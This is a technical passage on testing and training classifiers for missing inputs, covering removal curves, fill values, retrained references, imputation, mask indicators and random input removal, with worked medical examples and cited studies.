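A model's answer to an incomplete case is hard to judge without knowing how much the remaining inputs reveal. An engineer can find out by deleting inputs in stages from complete test cases with known outcomes and recording the model's predictions at each stage. Plotting accuracy, confidence or entropy against the share of the input removed gives a *removal curve*. Its shape depends on the model, which inputs the engineer removes and what replaces them.

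### Choosing what to remove

The most useful test copies the failures that happen in practice. If a broken scanner takes out 40 measurements at once, the engineer should delete those 40 together. When nobody knows which failures to expect, removing inputs at random is a reasonable start. For a stress test, the engineer can first remove the inputs the model relies on most.

Which inputs are removed can matter more than how many. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased parts of photographs of 200 kinds of bird and trained new classifiers on what was left. With half of the pixels erased at random, the classifiers were right 71% of the time. With one rectangle covering half of the image, they were right 28% of the time. With 90% erased, the figures were 62% and 5%. Scattered pixels still show the outline of the whole bird, but a large rectangle can hide it. A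 test with random pixels would therefore badly underestimate the effect of mud on a camera lens.

Removing the most relevant inputs first requires a method for ranking them, and such methods are hard to check. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ranking method can do well when the most relevant pixels are removed first and poorly when the least relevant are removed first. Song and colleagues smoothed the maps that such methods produce. Smoothing cannot add information about the model, but it made the removals more damaging in 150 of 162 comparisons, apparently because removing pixels according to a smooth map erases solid areas. A steep removal curve may therefore partly reflect the shape of the removed areas.

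The removals should also be *nested*, so that each level keeps all the gaps from the level before. For random removal, the engineer can shuffle each case's inputs once, then delete the first quarter, the first half and so on. Without nesting, a patient's blood test might be missing at 25% but present at 50%, and the model's confidence could rise for that reason alone. Yang and colleagues nested their removals when they hid parts of a model's reasoning. They also averaged over three random selections at each partial level, since a single selection may happen to include or miss a crucial passage.

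### Choosing the fill value

The test should use the same fill value as deployment, because the hospital will rely on the model and that fill value together. Repeating the test with a second fill value shows how much the result depends on the fill value. If the two curves clearly differ, lost information cannot fully explain both.

Some fill values hide too little of the input. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring over segments of an image. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information than using one colour for all segments, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller. Many small patches of average colour form a coarse copy of the picture, so a model can seem robust because it still receives much of the image. Black squares hide more but can cause missingness bias.

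Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 methods that explain a model by removing its inputs, and worked out which kinds of removal agree with probability theory. They count an input as removed only if its value no longer affects the prediction. They then proved that, for a given distribution of inputs, there is exactly one consistent way to extend a classifier from complete to incomplete cases. This is the averaging rule. The other methods agree with it only under certain conditions:

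| Way of removing inputs | When it agrees with probability theory |
|---|---|
| Average over the missing values, given the observed ones | Whenever the distribution used for the average is right |
| Train one model with random gaps, or a separate model for each set of observed inputs | If training finds the best possible model |
| Average over values taken from random other cases | If the missing inputs are independent of the observed ones |
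| Insert a fixed fill value | Only for a population in which everyone has that value |
| Blur part of an image | Never, because the blurred part still carries information |

In the earlier two-test example, filling in a negative result for the missing test B gave a patient with a positive test A a probability of 0.20. That probability would be right only if everyone tested negative on B.

An engineer testing a deployed system often cannot choose its fill value, so the table is more useful for constructing the reference prediction to compare with the system's output.

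### Comparing the model with a retrained reference

A fall in accuracy after a removal can come from lost information or from an unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these two causes by removing inputs from the training cases as well and training a new network from scratch. To the new network, the fill value is a familiar sign that a pixel is missing. They designed this procedure, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", to check methods that rank pixels by importance, but it also works for testing a predictor.

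In their ImageNet experiment, a convolutional network classified 76.68% of complete images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%, averaged over five training runs. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for at least that accuracy, so at least 63 of the 76 points that the original network lost were not due to missing information.

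Hooker and colleagues found the same problem in a small artificial dataset where only four of the 16 inputs were related to the outcome. When they removed the 12 unrelated inputs first, the original linear model's accuracy soon fell, but retrained models lost no accuracy until they began removing the related ones. All the inputs shared a source of noise, and the original model had probably learned to use the unrelated inputs to cancel it. Without those inputs, its weights no longer cancelled the noise, but a retrained model could do so using the inputs that were left.

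ROAR compares accuracies, whereas a test of confident errors also has to compare probabilities. At each level, the engineer should compute mean confidence, entropy and calibration error for both the original model and the retrained reference. The average probability of each class is useful too, because the averaging rule requires it to stay the same when inputs go missing at random. A convenient summary is the gap in log loss,

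$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the reference gave to the true answer in case $i$, and $r_i$ is the probability that the tested model gave to it. If the reference is perfect, the expected gap is zero when the tested model gives the same probabilities and positive otherwise. A retrained network is only an approximation, and it can be overconfident itself, so it needs its own calibration check on held-out cases with the same gaps.

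Training a new network for every possible combination of missing inputs is seldom practical. Covert and colleagues prove that a single network, trained on many examples with inputs removed at random, can give the right prediction for every combination if training finds the best possible model. They also describe a *surrogate*, a network trained to reproduce the original model's full-input predictions from incomplete inputs. The surrogate approximates the average of those predictions, including any errors. If the tested model matches the surrogate but not the reference trained on true outcomes, the tested model was probably at fault before any inputs went missing.

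The gaps can also reveal the answer. Rong and colleagues consider the task of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of an image. If the engineer removes the most relevant pixels, the object disappears, but a retrained network can tell where it was from the position of the gap. The reference then performs much better than it could from the remaining pixels alone. Rong and colleagues reduce this leak by filling the gaps with values that make them hard to locate. The engineer can also choose the gaps without looking at the image or the outcome, for example at random. But if doctors in practice skip scans for people who look well, the reference should learn from the gaps, and the best test cases are real records with their original gaps.

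### Four results in a worked example

In this invented example, 300 of 900 patients have a disease, and a model uses three tests to predict who has it. Each test gives the right result for 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people, and the tests' errors are independent. With all three results, the model gives the correct probabilities, and its top answer is right for 90% of patients. An engineer then removes one test, then two, then all three. The table shows four ways the model might respond. Slashes separate the values for one, two and three missing tests.

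| Result | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Entropy (bits) | ECE | Average probability of disease (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy decline | 85 / 80 / 67 | 85 / 80 / 67 | 0.50 / 0.67 / 0.92 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| Confident error | 85 / 80 / 67 | 88 / 98 / 67 | 0.37 / 0.12 / 0.92 | 0.03 / 0.18 / 0 | 34 / 39 / 33 |
| Premature collapse to the base rate | 67 / 67 / 67 | 67 / 67 / 67 | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
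| Drift to one class | 85 / 67 / 67 | 88 / 95 / 99 | 0.41 / 0.24 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.28 / 0.33 | 20 / 5 / 1 |

The model with the healthy decline gives the reference prediction at every level. The model with confident errors gives the remaining tests extra weight to make up for the missing ones. With two tests missing, it treats a single positive result like three and predicts a 97% probability of disease instead of the correct 67%. The third model returns the base rate as soon as any test is missing, and the fourth treats every missing test as negative.

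The model that makes confident errors is as accurate as the reference at every level, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Comparing its confidence with its accuracy does, because its confidence is 98% when only 80% of its answers are right. The drifting model is also overconfident, but its average probability of disease falls from 33% to 5% when two tests are missing, which suggests that the fill value is the cause.

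Premature collapse is harder to detect because a model that returns the base rate is perfectly calibrated. With two tests missing, this model is right for 67% of patients, and an engineer without a reference might conclude the remaining test is useless. The reference is right for 80%, which shows that the test is informative and the model isn't using it.

With two tests missing, the gap in log loss is about 0.49 bits per patient for the model with confident errors, 0.25 for the collapsed one and 0.67 for the drifting one. With one test missing, the gap is only 0.04 for the model with confident errors but 0.42 for the collapsed one, which discards two good results. So the number of missing tests can determine whether overconfidence or indecision does more damage. With all three tests missing, the first three models return the base rate, so removing everything at once would reveal only the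 drift.

### When a flat curve is correct

If the inputs overlap, a model can be right to stay confident through most of a removal test. In an extreme example, Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, built models that use the activity of other neurons to predict whether a neuron in a mouse's hippocampus is active. He removed random inputs by averaging over their possible states, without refitting the models. Removing nearly 90% of a neuron's inputs had little effect on how much information the rest gave about its activity. Beyond that point, the remaining inputs gave almost no information. A test that stopped at 75% would have missed the drop, so a test of overlapping inputs needs several levels close to complete removal.

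*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) treats a flat confidence curve as a fault. A model answered questions about videos, first with 18 frames per video and then with 6. Its confidence changed by less than 6%, which the paper contrasts with a 67% fall, in proportion to the lost frames. Probability theory doesn't require a proportional fall, which would take a confidence of 90% down to 30%. Neighbouring frames often show nearly the same scene, so the 12 missing frames may reveal nothing that the remaining 6 do not.

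The same paper reports that the error rate among answers above a given confidence threshold stayed similar, which suggests that the model's high-confidence answers were about as reliable with 6 frames as with 18. A model trained to answer from 6 frames would be a better comparison than the proportional line.

### A five-step test of a vision-language model

*Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (Muhamath, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, by gradually covering the part of each image that a question depends on. The photographs came from GQA, a dataset that marks the position of each object. If a question was about the colour of a car, for example, a grey rectangle covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the car's bounding box. The rectangles had the same centre,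 so each one contained the previous one. An automated quality check accepted 176 of 250 candidate questions, which gave 880 images, five for each question.

Accuracy fell from 64.2% on the complete images to 35.8% when the whole box was covered. The model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens (pieces of words) in its answer, fell from −0.318 to −0.570, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability per token from about 73% to 57%. Average entropy rose from 0.83 to 1.38. The model became less confident as the evidence disappeared, though its confidence apparently fell by less than its accuracy. This comparison is rough because confidence was measured for tokens rather than whole answers, and the strict marking treated "tan" and "khaki" as different answers.

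Individual sequences were much less orderly than the averages. Each sequence has four steps from one level to the next, and confidence rose on 307 of the 704 steps, or 43.6%. Confidence rose at least once in 162 of the 176 sequences, or 92%. In one example, the model's confidence rose under a small mask and rose again under the full mask, after its answer had changed from right to wrong.

To check that the lost evidence had caused the fall in accuracy, Muhamath placed a grey mask of the same size elsewhere in the image for 170 of the questions. At full size, this mask reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 28.2 points for the mask over the relevant object. The difference was 27.6 points (95% confidence interval 20.0 to 34.7).

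This control takes much less compute than retraining, but it cannot replace a retrained reference. A rectangle beside the car leaves the car visible, so it does not show how the model responds to a grey box in the car's place. About a third of the questions were about colour, and for some of these the box may have suggested the answer "grey". The control also doesn't estimate how accurate or confident a good model would be without the object.

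### Why counting rises can mislead

Muhamath calls the share of steps on which confidence rises the *evidence monotonicity violation rate*. For $N$ sequences, with $R_{i,k}$ as the confidence for question $i$ at level $k$, it is

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{4N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=0}^{3} \mathbf{1}\big[R_{i,k+1} > R_{i,k}\big]$$

where the last term is 1 if confidence rises and 0 otherwise. The harmless masks had a violation rate of 0.528, compared with 0.434 for the masks over the relevant objects. Judged by this number alone, the model would seem to respond worse when it loses nothing it needs.

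The violation rate ignores how large each change is. When the mask covers an irrelevant part of the image, confidence moves up or down only slightly at each step. About half of these small movements will be upward, even if nothing is wrong. A model that ignored the image and always gave the same confidence would also have a perfect violation rate of zero. Muhamath therefore relies on the changes in accuracy, confidence and entropy to interpret the control.

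The 92% figure is also mostly a result of the number of steps. If every step had an independent 43.6% chance of a rise, about 90% of four-step sequences would contain at least one. A test with more steps would produce a higher figure.

A single rise in confidence need not be an error, because entropy has to rise only on average when inputs are removed. In the three-test example, confidence in the reference prediction rises on 11% of steps, and 32% of patients have at least one rise. For instance, for a patient with two positive results and one negative, confidence rises from 67% to 89% when the negative result is removed.

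Confidence can also rise for good reason when part of an image is masked. Muhamath points out that a mask can hide something distracting, and that the surroundings may still reveal the answer. If the answer changes between two levels of masking, the two confidences also refer to different claims. These reasons don't show that 43.6% is an acceptable rate for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, since nobody has measured the rate for a retrained reference on the same images. Reporting the size of the rises and comparing them with the reference's would be more informative.

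### Training a score to follow the order of the evidence

Muhamath also tried to make confidence follow the order of the masks. He left the vision-language model unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict whether its answer was right. The classifier used 2,048 values from the model's last layer together with its confidence and entropy. One version trained only on whether each answer was right, using cross-entropy. The other had an additional *ordering loss*:

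$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{k=0}^{3} \max\big(0,\; m - (g_{i,k} - g_{i,k+1})\big)$$

Here $g_{i,k}$ is the classifier's logit for question $i$ at level $k$, and the margin $m$ was 0.05. The loss is zero when the logit falls by at least 0.05 at every step, and it grows when the logit falls by less or rises. Training requires the whole sequence of masked images, but the trained classifier needs only the image it is classifying.

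On masked images, the model's own confidence had a violation rate of 0.436. Training classifiers on right and wrong answers accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the rate to 0.330, and adding the ordering loss lowered it further to 0.303. Muhamath then tested the classifiers on held-out questions with blurred objects, which had not appeared in training. There the ordering loss reduced the rate from 0.449 to 0.402, compared with about 0.42 for the model's own confidence. The 95% confidence intervals for both of the ordering loss's reductions exclude zero. The effect therefore carried over to blurring, although a blurred car is only partly missing because it keeps most of its colour.

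The ordering loss did not help decide which answers to trust. When the system answered only the highest-scoring half of the cases, 27.3% of its answers were wrong using the model's own confidence as the score, compared with 35.9% using either classifier. The classifiers had 2,050 inputs and at most 880 examples to learn from, so they may have fitted accidental patterns. In a separate comparison, a classifier given only the model's confidence ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 76% of the time. Adding entropy and the internal values reduced this to 63%.

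The ordering loss compares versions of the same question, but choosing which answers to trust requires comparing different questions. A score can fall as each object is removed and still be too high for all the hard questions. The loss also penalizes every rise, including correct ones like the increase from 67% to 89% in the three-test example.

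## Choosing how the model represents and learns from missing inputs

If a model fails a removal test, an engineer can change what it receives in place of a missing input or retrain it on incomplete cases. The first option takes less work. In the earlier two-test example, the network calculates the right probability from complete records. The table shows how three ways of filling gaps affect its output when the laboratory loses one or both results.

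| Results available | Right probability | Fill in the mean | Fill in the expected value | Average over random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive, B missing | 50% | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| A negative, B missing | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Both missing | 10% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 10% |

Filling in the mean requires storing only one number per input, but here it gives the wrong probability in every row. The error is worst for the patient without any results. Most patients test negative, so the means are close to the code for a negative result, and the network treats both missing tests as mostly negative.

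*Conditional imputation* predicts each missing value from the observed ones, which requires training a second model. After a positive A, B is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its expected value is 0 and the predicted disease probability is correct. After a negative A, B's expected value is −0.59. This is a better guess at B than the overall mean of −0.48, but it makes the predicted disease probability slightly less accurate. When both results are missing, the method has no observed values to use, so it fills in the means.

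*Multiple imputation* draws several plausible values for each gap, runs the model on each version and averages the outputs. With enough draws from the right distribution, this is the averaging rule, so an empty record gets the base rate. But getting close to the right answer can take many draws. After a positive A, each draw gives either 80% or 20%, so an average of ten draws typically misses the correct 50% by about 9 points. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* notes that if the training records have gaps too, a developer may have to train several models and run each on several versions of every new case. With five models and ten versions, that would mean 50 runs per patient. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, also consider the method ineffective for inputs with very many values, such as a whole scan.

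### Training on filled-in records

The errors in the table come from a network that never received a fill value during training. If the developer also trains it on records with missing B results, filled with the mean of −0.48, a large enough network can learn to treat that number as a code for "missing" and return 50% after a positive A. This is possible because no patient has an actual B result of −0.48.

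*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* proves that this works for almost any smooth way of filling gaps. As the number of training cases grows, a learner flexible enough to fit any function approaches the best possible prediction, whatever caused the gaps. To see why, imagine records with three inputs as points in space. If the developer fills gaps with constants, records with one missing value lie on a plane, those with two lie on a line, and empty records share a single point. The learner can therefore almost always tell from a record's position which inputs were missing. For empty records, the best output is their average outcome, which is the base rate if the gaps are uninformative.

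The theorem does not establish how many training cases this takes. The best prediction can jump at the fill value, which makes it hard to learn. After constant filling, even a simple linear relationship can break into a separate piece for each pattern of missing inputs. Filling in expected values does not generally remove the jumps. The paper recommends training the imputation and the predictor together, which gave the best results in its simulations.

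### Adding a mask indicator

A *mask indicator* is an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present. Indicators add little computation, although they can double the number of inputs. In the two-test network with mean filling, indicator weights of 1.41 for A and 0.67 for B would give the right probability in all three rows.

That works because the two tests err independently. When inputs are correlated, a model may need to respond more strongly to one if another is missing. In a model without hidden layers, a missingness indicator can only add a constant, so it cannot change how strongly the model responds to another input. A network with hidden layers can learn to make that adjustment.

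*Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) tests when better imputation is worth the effort. They hid 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets completely at random and predicted a numerical outcome. They combined four ways of filling gaps with three types of model, with and without indicators of which values were missing. Imputation by random forests (averages of many decision trees) tended to give the best predictions, and imputation by the mean the worst. The difference shrank when the model also received indicators and was barely noticeable for XGBoost, the strongest of the three models. XGBoost with random-forest imputation and indicators beat every other combination on only 4 of the 19 datasets.

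Better imputation helped much more when Le Morvan and Varoquaux replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that depended linearly on the inputs. They chose random gaps because these are the most favourable to imputation. Better imputation helped less when the gaps depended on the missing values. Earlier benchmarks that they review also favour simple methods. In one, on large health databases, no method was significantly better than filling in the mean and adding indicators.

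The indicators helped even though the gaps were random and so carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux cite a proof that the best linear predictor gives indicators a weight of zero in this case. A more flexible model can use them, probably because they show which values are real and which were filled in. The two-test network needs them for a related reason, since the probability of disease is not a linear function of the test results. But the benchmark scored only numerical predictions, so it doesn't show whether better imputation would improve a classifier's confidence.

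Some models have a built-in equivalent of an indicator. SAINT, a transformer for tables, learns a separate code for each input's missing values. XGBoost sends cases with a missing value down whichever branch of a tree reduces the training error. Both need gaps in the training data, because complete records give the model no basis for choosing a code or a branch. Similarly, a model with indicators will return the base rate for an empty record only if its training prepared it for such records.

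### Training a separate model for each pattern

A developer can avoid fill values by training one model on test A alone, another on test B alone and a third on both. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost studied this approach in 2007. Each model learns to predict the outcome from the inputs it receives, so ordinary training moves it toward the reference prediction. For a patient without any results, the prediction is the base rate.

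The drawback of training a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs is the number of models required. Four types of scan need only 16, but the 13 risk factors for acute heart failure would need 8,192. Each model can train on every patient who has the inputs it uses, provided the gaps are uninformative. If they are informative, it should train only on patients with exactly the same gaps, and there may be too few of them when the pattern is rare.

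Training one model per input and averaging the outputs of those available gives too low a probability when the inputs reinforce each other. For a patient who is positive on both tests, the models for A and B return 50% and 31%, which average to about 40%. The correct probability is 80%, higher than either output, because each positive result strengthens the evidence from the other.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this shortcut for detecting prostate cancer from three types of MRI scan. With all three scans available, it ranked patients almost as well as a single network that combined them. It ranked a random cancer case above a random healthy one with probability 0.766, compared with 0.774 for the single network. But its F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.31, compared with 0.67. F1 depends on which cases cross the alarm threshold,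 so the averaged probabilities were probably too high or too low.

### Masking inside the network

For images, an engineer can stop an existing network from processing the missing region at all. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed *layer masking*, which repeats three steps at each convolutional layer:

1. It fills a narrow strip along the edge of the gap with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the edge does not look like part of an object.
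2. It applies the layer's filters as usual.
3. It keeps every output that depends on at least one visible value and blanks out the rest.

Near the end, the network averages its features over the visible area only, which requires no retraining. With half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Averaged over all levels of removal, its accuracy was 58%, compared with 24% when the missing patches were filled with grey and 18% when they were filled with black.

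Layer masking also hides the outline of the gap. A pair of sunglasses covered exactly with black still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the main object in each photograph, then cut the mask into four rectangles and moved each to the opposite corner, which removed the outline but kept the covered area the same. On average, the network depended least on the outline with layer masking. A network trained with grey patches worked well with grey filling, but still used the outline to recognize some objects, including sunglasses.

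Dropping the tokens for missing patches in a vision transformer has a similar effect to layer masking. It is simpler and requires less computation, but it can only remove whole patches, whereas layer masking can follow an object's outline pixel by pixel.

Both methods remove the misleading fill value without teaching the network how much information it has lost. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured accuracy and the spread of the predicted labels, so their results do not show whether the network's confidence was right. The last step of layer masking divides by the visible share of the image, so its output is undefined when the whole image is missing. A transformer may still produce an answer after losing every patch, but ordinary training does not tie that answer to the base rate. In both cases, the surrounding software should return the base rate instead.

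### Why removing inputs at random in training works

A developer who can retrain the network can prepare it for gaps by creating them. Each time a training case comes up, the software removes a random selection of its inputs, inserts a placeholder for each and keeps the original label. The network then trains with ordinary cross-entropy. Nobody tells it how uncertain to be, yet training pushes its output toward the reference prediction:

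1. After the removal, some training cases look exactly alike, with the same observed inputs and the same gaps. The network receives identical numbers for all of them, so it must give them the same prediction.
2. Suppose two thirds of these cases belong to class A and one third to class B. If the network gives class A a probability of $q$, its average loss on the group is
$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2 q - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2(1-q)$$
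3. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when $\tfrac{2}{3}/q = \tfrac{1}{3}/(1-q)$. The solution is $q = \tfrac{2}{3}$, or about 0.67.
4. The removal ignored both the values and the labels, so these cases are a fair sample of all cases with the same observed inputs. The share in class A therefore estimates $P(A \mid x_{obs})$, the reference prediction.

Every label in the group is certain, but the best output is 0.67, which gives a loss of 0.92 bits per case. A uniform prediction of 0.50 gives a loss of 1 bit, and an overconfident 0.99 gives 2.22 bits. Cross-entropy thus penalizes both underconfidence and overconfidence, even when the labels are not softened.

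The same holds for any number of classes. If $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the group and $q_k$ is the network's probability for it, the loss is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log q_k = H(\pi) + \sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{\pi_k}{q_k}$$

The network cannot change the first term, which is the entropy of the group. The second term is never negative and is zero only when every $q_k$ equals $\pi_k$. When the software removes every input, all training cases look alike, so the best output is the base rate of the training data. If the developer balanced the classes first, that rate can differ from the base rate among real patients.

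Four conditions have to hold for this to work:

- **The removal must be independent of the values and the outcome.** If the software deleted test B only from healthy patients' records, every training patient with a missing B would be healthy, and the network would learn that a missing B rules out the disease.
- **The network must be able to recognize the placeholder.** Otherwise it cannot separate missing values from real ones.
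- **The network must have enough capacity.** One set of weights has to give the right response for every pattern of gaps.
- **The training must cover the patterns that occur in use.** Nguyen and colleagues show that the total loss is a sum over patterns, each weighted by how often the software creates it. A pattern that never comes up has a weight of zero, so the loss does not constrain the network's answer to it.

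The last condition is easy to violate. If the software removes each of a scanner's 40 measurements independently with probability one half, all 40 will disappear together only about once in a trillion cases. To prepare the network for a broken scanner, the software should sometimes remove all 40 at once.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the benefit when they classified trees from a street photograph and an aerial one. When the model had only the street photograph, its F1 score in Columbus was 0.36 without random removal in training. Randomly removing individual image features raised the score to 0.38, and removing all of a photograph's features at once raised it to 0.42.

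### Knockout and the choice of placeholder

Nguyen and colleagues call their version of this training *Knockout*. They recommend a placeholder value that no real input would take, and the two-test example shows why. Suppose the software removes test B from half of the training records and replaces it with the code for a negative result. Among 100 patients with a positive A, the network then receives a negative B for the 50 whose result was removed, 25 of whom are ill, and for 25 who tested negative, 5 of whom are ill. It can't distinguish the two groups, so its best prediction for all of them is 30 in 75, or 40%. That is too low for a missing B (50%) and too high for a real negative (20%), so a bad placeholder also makes predictions worse for complete records.

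The recommended placeholder depends on the type of input:

| Input | Placeholder |
|---|---|
| Category, such as a blood group | An extra category |
| Number with a fixed range, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | −1 |
| Number without limits, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 | 10 or −10 |
| Image or long list of features | All zeros, or the mean image |

The earlier fill value of −9 was disastrous for a network trained on complete records. An extreme value is useful here because the network learns during training that it marks a missing input. For images, though, filling with −1 can make training unstable, and the mean works better. A single measurement is often close to its mean, but a real image is almost never average in every pixel, so the network can still distinguish a mean-filled image from a real one.

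The most direct test of the argument was a simulation with two inputs, in which Nguyen and colleagues could estimate the right probabilities given each input alone. With one input missing, a network trained on complete cases and given the mean in place of the missing input was wrong 39.7% of the time. Knockout was wrong 25.6% of the time, close to the 25.3% for a direct estimate from the remaining input, and its probabilities nearly matched the right ones. When they used the mean as Knockout's placeholder, its error rate with one input missing rose to 35.5%. Its error rate on complete cases rose from 0.07% to 2.1%, the kind of damage that the "negative" placeholder causes.

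Results on medical data were good but less consistent. When the task was to outline brain tumours from four types of MRI scan, Knockout did better than filling in missing scans for every combination of gaps, and equally well when all four scans were present. In the prostate task, it raised the F1 score from 0.43 to 0.64 when only T2 scans were available. The ranking measure rose only from 0.687 to 0.694, so most of the improvement probably came from a more suitable overall level of predicted probabilities. With only ADC scans, Knockout did worse than filling in zeros on both measures. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure calibration in these medical tests or compare Knockout with separate models for each pattern of missing inputs. They also expect it to be less effective with small networks or little data.

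Real training records often already have gaps, which may be informative. To predict Alzheimer's disease, Nguyen and colleagues used −10 for values that were already missing and 10 for those that Knockout removed, so the network can learn a different meaning for each. Users of the model have to know which kind of gap a new patient's record has. A later section discusses what happens when the meaning of a gap changes.

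### Fixing the answer for an empty record

Random removal rarely produces an entirely empty record. With 13 inputs and a removal probability of one half, it happens once in 8,192 cases, and complete records are just as rare. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, solve this by using every training case three times:

- once complete, with the full model's prediction as the target;
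- once with every input masked, with the average prediction as the target;
- once with each input masked at random with a probability of one half, again with the full model's prediction as the target.

One third of the training therefore pulls the output for an empty record toward the average, which they call the *null model*. They train a surrogate for an existing model, and demonstrated this on about 678,000 French car-insurance policies, where the existing model predicted how often drivers make claims. A developer who trains a classifier on real outcomes could do the same by adding copies of records with all the inputs removed and the labels kept.

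Richman and Wüthrich disagree with Nguyen and colleagues about the placeholder for missing inputs. They take its values from a real case near the centre of the data whose prediction with all inputs present is within 0.1% of the average, so the network already gives nearly the right answer for an empty record when training starts. A remote placeholder, with every scaled input set to 2, should work equally well in theory, but it made their network harder to train.

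A central placeholder avoids a conflict when every input is missing, but it can still cause one when only some are. Vehicle age in their data is a whole number of years, so if the placeholder is 5, the network receives the same value for a five-year-old car and a car of unknown age. An indicator for missing values would remove the ambiguity and still allow a central placeholder.

### How much to remove

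Removing more inputs in training prepares a network for larger gaps but can reduce its accuracy on complete cases. Bacciu and Crecchi measured this in networks that process sequences in *Augmenting Recurrent Neural Networks Resilience by Dropout*. One task was to predict from four radio signals whether a person was about to change rooms. Ordinary networks' accuracy fell to about 70% as soon as one signal was missing. Networks trained with random removal were slightly less accurate with all four signals, but their accuracy fell more slowly as signals went missing. In another task, predicting deaths in intensive care from 31 inputs, random removal clearly helped only one of the three types of network. They found that removing no more than 20% of the inputs was a good compromise.

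Part of the drop in performance on complete cases may come from a standard dropout step that they also used. After training, this step multiplies the input weights by the share of inputs kept during training. With a share of 0.8, it would lower the two-test network's probability for a patient with two positive results from 80% to 66%. A developer who wants the reference prediction for each pattern should leave this step out.

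In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 100% of the pixels in small training images with random values and left the labels intact. The images did not indicate which pixels had been replaced. Networks trained with 75% of the pixels replaced still correctly classified 80 to 90% of clean handwritten digits, and 70 to 80% of clean images of clothing and Japanese characters.

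Their theory explains how this is possible. Each corrupted image contains very little information, but the noise tends to cancel out over many images, leaving the average image of each class. For very wide networks near complete corruption, they derive that the predicted class is the one with the highest score

$$s_i = \sum_k x_k \left(\bar{x}_k^{(i)} - \bar{x}_k\right)$$

where $x_k$ is pixel $k$ of the new image, $\bar{x}_k^{(i)}$ is the average of that pixel over the clean training images of class $i$, and $\bar{x}_k$ is its average over all of them. The network has become a classifier by class averages, whatever its depth. The theory also predicts how much data this takes. Going from 90% to 95% corruption halves the surviving signal, and it takes four times as many training images to make up for that. At 100% the scores no longer affect the output, which is then the same for every class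 apart from random fluctuations. The main derivation assumes equally common classes, so this matches both the base rate and the uniform prediction.

A classifier that relies on class averages cannot use combinations of inputs, even when no inputs are missing. Suppose two independent markers are each raised in half of all people, and a person is ill if exactly one of them is raised. Each marker has the same average among ill and healthy people, so the class averages are useless, although the two markers together determine the answer. This limitation is much less visible on the image datasets because their class averages differ clearly. In experiments, the theory fitted well only when about 90% or more of the pixels were random.

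Replacing removed inputs with a recognizable placeholder does not have to do this much harm. In the marker example, a large enough network can learn to be certain when both markers are present and to return 50% when one is missing. It still needs enough complete training cases to learn what the two markers mean together, which is a reason to leave many cases intact. Nguyen and colleagues removed no inputs from about half of their training batches.

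Tahmassebpur and colleagues also corrupted the test images, and found that networks did best when the training images were corrupted about as much. If the test level is unknown, they suggest corrupting about 65% of the training pixels, which gave the best average accuracy on the digits. That average gives equal weight to every level from clean images to pure noise, so a hospital where most records are nearly complete should remove far less of its training data.

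### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Choice | Prediction when everything is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot change, and good data show how its inputs vary together | Multiple imputation | Base rate, with enough draws |
| The data are tables, and the training records already have gaps | Mean filling with mask indicators and a flexible model | Base rate, if training included empty records |
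| Only a few patterns of gaps occur | A separate model for each pattern | Base rate |
| An image classifier cannot be retrained | Layer masking or dropped tokens | Unreliable, so the software should return the base rate |
| Many patterns can occur, and retraining is possible | Random removal that copies the expected failures, with a recognizable placeholder | Base rate of the training data, if training included empty records |

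## Training a model to be less confident when it sees less

Randomly removing inputs during training makes a network less confident on incomplete cases, even though every label stays certain. Some developers want a larger or more dependable drop in confidence, so they soften the labels, penalize confidence directly or train the model to refuse to answer. These methods can make the model less confident than the reference prediction, so that it fails to use evidence in the remaining inputs.

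In the earlier group of training cases that look alike after the removal, two thirds belong to class A, so ordinary labels teach the network to answer 0.67. Suppose the developer thinks nobody could be certain about such cases, and gives the true class a target of 0.7 and the other class 0.3. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the average target, which for class A is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.57$$

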